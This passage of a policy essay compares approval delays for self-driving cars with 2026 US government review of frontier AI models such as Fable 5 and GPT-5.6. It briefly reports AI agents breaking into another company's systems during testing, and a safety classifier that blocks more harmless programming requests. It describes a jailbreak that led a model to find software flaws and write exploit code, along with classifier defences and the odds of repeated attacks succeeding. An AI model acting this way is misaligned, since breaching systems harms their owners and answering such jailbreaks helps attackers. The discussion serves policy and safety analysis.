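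Almost half of this gain depends on the assumption that early release speeds up improvement. If developers learned just as fast from private testing, the wait would last ten years and lead to 50,000 more deaths than early release. Early release would still be better, because the cars are safer than human drivers from the first day. But if the first cars were more dangerous than human drivers, faster learning would be the only argument for releasing them.

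The result also depends on the public not turning against the technology. Suppose a shocking crash after two years keeps automated cars off the road until year 16. By then early release has saved 3,600 lives, while the waiting policy, with no such crash, has saved 9,000 in its first year alone.

The only real test so far of whether one company's crash sets back the whole industry came in October 2023, when a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its taxis in 2024. Waymo kept operating and grew. The crash ended Cruise's taxi business but didn't set back the whole industry, though a crash by the market leader might.

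A third assumption is that somebody knows the cars are 10% safer. By the kind of statistics Kalra and Paddock used, a developer would need around 50 billion miles of driving for a good chance of showing a 10% lower death rate, but less than a billion to show a 75% lower one. So the lenient policy, which looks best in the model, would be the hardest for an authority to apply. The authority would have to judge by crashes and injuries instead of deaths, or risk approving cars that are slightly less safe than human drivers.

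None of this is an argument for supervised systems in particular. Kalra and Groves modelled cars that drive themselves more safely than people do. FSD improves safety only if the same driver is safer with it than without it. ETSC says independent research has found no benefit from this kind of assistance beyond that of the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires.

### Why buyers chose supervised systems

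Waiting for approval did hold Drive Pilot back in America, where Mercedes needed permission to raise the system's maximum speed. But German customers had the faster version, and demand there was too weak as well. S&P Global says level 3 options in Germany disappointed buyers because they were of limited use and regularly switched themselves off.

Since January 2023, UN regulations have let authorities approve level 3 systems for up to 130 km/h, so the rules did not keep the German version at 95 km/h. Mercedes may have found the evidence for higher speeds too expensive to produce, but it had its own reason to want that evidence because the company would have to pay for the crashes.

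Price also mattered. Drive Pilot needed expensive laser sensors, and TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* lists rising costs, supplier problems, limited usefulness and the rules on where such systems may operate among the reasons for the pause. In 2024 Tesla cut its American subscription to $99 a month, less than half of what Mercedes charged. A Tesla also costs far less than an S-Class, so most Tesla buyers were not choosing between the two systems.

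Marketing probably helped Tesla too. Customers could easily think that "Full Self-Driving" doesn't need constant supervision, which is why Germany wanted a different name. Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of buyers why they chose one system over the other, so we can't tell how much the name contributed.

Coverage is the most convincing explanation, because a system that works on the whole journey is useful every day, unlike one that works only in motorway traffic jams. The difference in coverage comes mainly from who is responsible for a crash. Even if regulators had dropped their approval requirement for level 3, Mercedes would have had to be sure that Drive Pilot could handle rain, darkness and open roads before telling drivers they could look away.

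## Frontier AI models awaiting US government approval in 2026

Until June 2026, American AI companies released new models whenever they judged them ready. That month the US government held up two of the most capable models. Anthropic's customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to most of its customers 13 days later than planned. No agency was certifying either model, because the government had not finished deciding what to test or how.

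### From a 90-day draft to a 30-day window

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. By May, the White House had drafted an executive order on such models. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints the draft in full. Under the draft, companies could volunteer to give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it more widely.

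President Trump called off the signing. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that. According to Gizmodo, his adviser David Sacks had warned him the night before that federal review could slow American companies and that a voluntary scheme might become compulsory.

Trump signed a revised version on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its section on frontier models repeats the draft almost word for word but shortens 90 days to 30. Both versions state that the section does not authorise compulsory licensing.

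Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified set of tests to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The public may have to wait longer, since the order doesn't limit how long these partners can have the model before its public release.

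| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Trump declines to sign the draft with a 90-day window |
| 2 June | Trump signs the order with a 30-day window |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The government imposes export controls, and Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 |
| 26 June | OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls, and Fable 5 returns the next day |
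| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone |
| 3 August | An official confirms that the review framework is final |
| 13 October | The framework is still unpublished |

### Fable 5 and the export controls

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes one model sold in two forms. Fable 5 is for everyone, and its safeguards pass risky requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is for a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure.

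Three days after the launch, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew both forms of the model from everyone. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

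The concern turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way of wording requests that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried could also write the exploit code. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 kept almost nothing from an attacker who knew about the other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but anyone with access to the report and those models could check it.

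To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the technique described in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The underlying model did not have to change, so the evidence about its abilities remained valid. The classifier is like a runtime guard in that respect, but it is learned software that nobody has verified.

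A block rate of 99% is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice the attempts would not be independent. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 data for 30 days, partly to spot people who keep trying, and says the few answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need.

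When customers regained access to Fable 5, it was also less useful and slightly more restricted, because the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. At launch, the safeguards interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic doesn't say what the figure was after the change.

This episode came closer to a freeze than its length suggests. Anthropic doubts that any developer can make a model completely resistant to such tricks, known as jailbreaks. It argues that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model, companies would have to stop releasing new ones. Unlike a three-week review, which only delays a release, a standard that no model can meet would stop releases altogether.

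Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have started work on a more workable standard that grades jailbreaks on four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do with other tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much skill and effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily someone could find it.

The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if weaker models really can do the same. A jailbreak that unlocked many kinds of attack with a single message would score high on the second and third. The grades would tie the response to the possible harm, as assurance levels do in aviation. But the companies drafting the grades would benefit from lenient ones, so a regulator would need to set the thresholds or at least check them.

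### GPT-5.6 and its 20 approved customers

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a small group of approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The next day OpenAI opened the model to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

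OpenAI complied, but its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), says such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government agreed to a full launch on 7 July, and Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) dates the release to 9 July.

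The 13 days are a fair measure of the delay because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch on 26 June. OpenAI had already been showing the government the model for about a month before that date, but this early access may not have delayed anything because OpenAI was spending several weeks on its own safety tests before the launch.

It is unclear what the government learned in those 13 days. OpenAI had already concluded that Sol, the most powerful version, was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete, working attack. The government has not said whether its own tests showed the same.

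No public figure exists for the cost of either episode, but OpenAI's testing gives some idea of what a company spends. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 chips for automated attacks on its own safeguards. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, that is about $1 million, excluding pay for staff and outside testers. Dutch regulators would have charged Tesla more than that for 18 months' work at the rate they billed. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before Fable 5's launch and has since promised to provide the government with staff and computing power for joint testing.

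### Setting the delays against the pace of AI

The time between Anthropic's releases provides a yardstick. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June and had released Fable 5.1 by 2 September, the date of Kelly's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* (2026). Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Using 2 September as the date for Fable 5.1, the intervals are 85 and 68 days, an average of about 77.

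A second comparison is how far the frontier is ahead of open-weight models, which users can download without anyone's permission. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

| Delay | Length | Share of the interval between releases | Share of a three-month open-weight gap |
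|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 in limited preview | 13 days | 17% | 14% |
| Fable 5 withdrawn | 19 days | 25% | 21% |
| Window in the signed order | 30 days | 39% | 33% |
| Window in the draft | 90 days | 117% | 99% |

If a developer finished a new version every 77 days and each review took 30 days, the best public model would be between 30 and 107 days old, by the formula for parallel reviews. Public models would lag behind the frontier but would be far from frozen. With a 90-day review, the developer would finish each new version before the public received the previous one. If open-weight developers kept up their pace, they would have roughly matched a closed model by the time it was released after such a review.

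Sacks's worry was therefore reasonable for the 90-day draft, if companies used the whole window and could not have spent that time on their own testing. The worry is weaker for the version Trump signed. A fixed 30-day delay would shorten a seven-month lead in released models to six months, and later reviews of the same length would not shorten it further. American laboratories' lead in internal capabilities need not shrink unless review also slows their research.

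Demanding high assurance might freeze AI systems behind the capability frontier. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that companies must hold a model in a high-security environment during the review and limit their own employees' access to it. Developers use their newest models to help build the next ones, so losing access for a month could hurt them more than losing a month of sales. But the restriction also addresses a real danger, since OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during testing, partly using a model OpenAI had not released. A review that controls only public release would not prevent such incidents.

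### A final framework that few people have read

The order gave officials until 1 August to define which models it covers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They roughly met that deadline. On 3 August an official told CBS News that the framework was complete (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), and the White House went through it with the leading companies the next day.

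The White House then declined to publish the framework. The tests and the threshold for coverage are classified, but the order does not classify the framework itself, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes, and observers had expected to see details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that nothing was public by 10 September. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* which models the framework covers and who has seen it.

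Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from leaks. Nolan reports that it applies to closed models that are state of the art and pose a national-security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said it defined neither term. Officials from several agencies review the models. They want a version as close to launch as possible, whereas in July they had been discussing early checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training.

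Test results from an early checkpoint may not hold for the finished model. Testing the final version avoids that problem, but it starts when the company is ready to sell and so delays the release, which Common Criteria vendors resented. Reviewers could develop their tests on a checkpoint and repeat them on the final version.

Secrecy makes planning harder because a company can't tell in advance whether its next model will count as state of the art. Companies that were not part of the discussions know even less. Vendors argued for months over the meaning of the Orange Book, but they could read it.

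Anthropic has released two more versions of Fable since the summer, but the release dates alone don't show whether the government reviewed them or how much of the time between releases any review took.

### How much assurance fits into 30 days

The review looks for dangerous hacking ability, and a month may be plenty of time for that. If a model breaks into a well-defended test network on the second day, reviewers know that it can. A failure is weaker evidence, since the testers may not have found the right instructions or tools, but a skilled team can still learn a good deal in a few weeks.

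A month of testing is far too short to support the kind of reliability claim that aircraft software requires. If 1,000 copies of a model ran for all 720 hours of a 30-day month without a failure, testers could claim with 95% confidence that the model fails at most once in 240,000 hours, which meets the target for level C aircraft software. Meeting the level A target would take more than four million copies. Both calculations assume that the tests resemble real use and that someone can tell quickly whether each hour's work contained a failure.

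The review also leaves out most of what evaluators examine in an airliner, such as traceability and partitioning. The executive order's tests cover only cyber capabilities. A model could pass them and still give dangerous medical advice or delete a customer's files.

Attackers make the statistics even worse because they search for failures instead of meeting them by chance. Before the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic, the US and British governments and outside groups attacked its safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. If they spent 3,000 hours, the usual formula supports a claim of at most one such jailbreak per 1,000 hours of similar effort. If a model has 100 million users and one in 100,000 spends an hour a day attacking it, that adds up to 1,000 hours of attacks a day, so the test results would be compatible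 with up to one universal jailbreak a day.

Testing before release could not have ruled out such weakness in Fable 5, so much of the assurance has to come from monitoring after release. The model may not have been that weak, and Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak by the end of June.

Some researchers want deeper checks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes four assurance levels for outside audits of AI companies. The first is a time-limited audit of particular systems. The fourth is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A 30-day review of one model is much closer to the first, and the short delays of 2026 are not evidence of how long a company would wait for the fourth.

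### Whether users switched

Critics of approval fear that it will drive customers to less safe models. The shutdown of Fable 5 is a poor test of this. It removed the best available model overnight and forced customers to use something else, but most of the obvious substitutes were no less safe. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed online, and OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5. Nobody had certified any of these models, including Fable 5.

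The more worrying substitutes are open-weight models, since users can remove their safeguards. Chinese companies make many of the best ones, and these models began growing in popularity long before the American restrictions. OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to models from many companies, analysed its own traffic in *State of AI*, a study from December 2025. Chinese open-weight models handled as little as 1.2% of weekly traffic in late 2024 and nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, at least five months before the government withdrew Fable 5.

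Attributing a high Chinese share in the summer of 2026 to the shutdown would require evidence of a jump above the existing trend. OpenRouter's customers are also mostly developers who can change models with a small edit to their code, so they should react to a shutdown faster than a bank or a hospital would. OpenRouter's figures count tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, so a cheap model that handles a lot of routine text can outrank an expensive one that does more valuable work.

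Price is the other explanation for switching, and its effect is hard to separate from that of access. These are the costs, at list prices, of a job that requires a model to read a million tokens and write 200,000.

| Model | Price per million tokens read / written | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | $10 / $50 | $20 |
| Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | $11 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $5.50 |
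| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 | $2.20 |

A company that preferred Sol to Fable 5 in July may have wanted to save money rather than avoid another shutdown. Sol would have cost it 45% less if both models needed the same number of tokens. A company that spent little on Fable 5 after it returned may have decided that Opus 4.8 was good enough for most of its work, which could have happened without any government action.

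A simple comparison of Fable 5's share in June and July cannot isolate the effect of the shutdown, because blocked requests, pricing and a new competitor could also have reduced its share in July. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a classifier that blocked more harmless requests. Many subscribers could use up to half their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, but had to pay extra to use it after that date. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July.

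The shutdown's effect is easier to isolate from 13 to 25 June, when Fable 5 was gone and GPT-5.6 had not yet arrived. Researchers with billing data could track where companies that had used Fable 5 in its first three days sent their requests. If nearly all went to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the shutdown caused little dangerous switching. Researchers could then check in August whether the companies that had tried an open-weight model were still using it. But companies had only three days to use Fable 5 before the shutdown, so it would still be a poor guide to what happens when people lose a model they have relied on for a year.

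Approval might even attract users. Nolan reports that the framework appears to leave out open-weight models, and that companies disagree about the effect. Some expect the makers of open-weight models to catch up more easily because they face fewer obstacles. Others fear that customers will prefer closed models that the government seems to have approved. Hospitals and banks might well prefer them, though criminals who want a model without safeguards would not.

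### Government users and unapproved AI at work

Government agencies face an additional wait. Most of them can use a cloud service only after it has been authorised, usually through FedRAMP, which checks the service's security rather than the quality of a model's answers. Authorisation used to take more than a year, but in 2025 the agency that runs FedRAMP said it had cut the time to about five weeks. Partitioning can also shorten the wait, because a company can often offer a new model inside a service that is already authorised.

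The Pentagon wants to adopt new models faster. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed officials to put the latest models into use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for future purchases. If a 30-day review came before release, military staff would get each model about 60 days after its developer finished it, which is still less than the 77 days between Anthropic's releases. However, the 30-day deadline is a target, and the Pentagon's record with secure operating systems is a reason to wait and see whether officials meet it.

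Review gives some organisations earlier access to new models. The 20 or so companies in OpenAI's preview had GPT-5.6 almost two weeks before their competitors. American organisations that defend important software began to regain access to Mythos 5 after 26 June, while the public was still waiting for Fable 5. The executive order encourages early access so that defenders can fix flaws before attackers find them. Early access is also a valuable favour that officials can grant, and they have published no criteria for receiving it.

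Employers run their own approval processes, which staff often ignore. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Almost half of the employees who used AI admitted using it in ways that broke company policy, such as putting sensitive information into free public tools.

This is good evidence that people will get around a rule when the alternative is a free website, but not that they did so because approved tools were out of date. Many employers had no approved tool, and some employees may have used a permitted tool in a forbidden way. To isolate the effect of outdated tools, a survey would have to ask people who had an approved assistant what they used the unapproved one for. As with medical chatbots, convenience may matter more than having the newest model.

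### Whether Congress should create a reviewer

Several critics with different politics say the United States now effectively has a licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post by the conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, made this argument on the day OpenAI began its limited preview. The left-leaning Center for American Progress agrees in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Review is voluntary, but companies have seen what happened to Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

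The centre wants Congress to replace this with a law that would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, but require it to disclose the restriction and allow the company to challenge it in court. The centre warns that an administration could currently delay one company's model in secret and approve a rival's. Anthropic also wants a law, and accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases as long as the process is transparent and based on technical facts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this, because a large company can afford such a process more easily than a small one.

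Others would change who does the checking. The NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres assess the standards. These centres already do classified work for the government, and their contracts limit what they may do for anyone else, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. The federation concedes that another assessor would add time but considers the delay manageable. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency in charge.

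One argument against a statutory reviewer is Sacks's point that review tends to grow. A voluntary 30 days could become compulsory, and then grow to 90 when reviewers fall behind. Congress can also take years to amend a law, while the models that prompted this one went through three versions in five months. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to the current arrangement because he sees it as licensing, and a law would make it permanent. Court appeals could protect a company from an unfair decision but would rarely be quick enough to keep a launch on schedule.

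California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but lets them release models without permission. Such a law causes hardly any lag, but the public must rely mostly on developers' evidence about themselves, which falls well short of high assurance. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI policy well beyond the state.

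Much of the dispute over the federal process is about secrecy, which a law could reduce without helping attackers. The government has good reason to hide the exact hacking tests, since developers could train models to do badly on them. It has less reason to hide how long a review may take, who carries it out or how a company can challenge the result.

A law could also let a company release its model after a set deadline unless the reviewer has given written reasons for stopping it. The deadline would have to be firmer than the FDA's 90-day goal for many medical devices. If open-weight models are three months behind, a review that often takes longer would hold back cooperating companies' models until free ones could do the same things.
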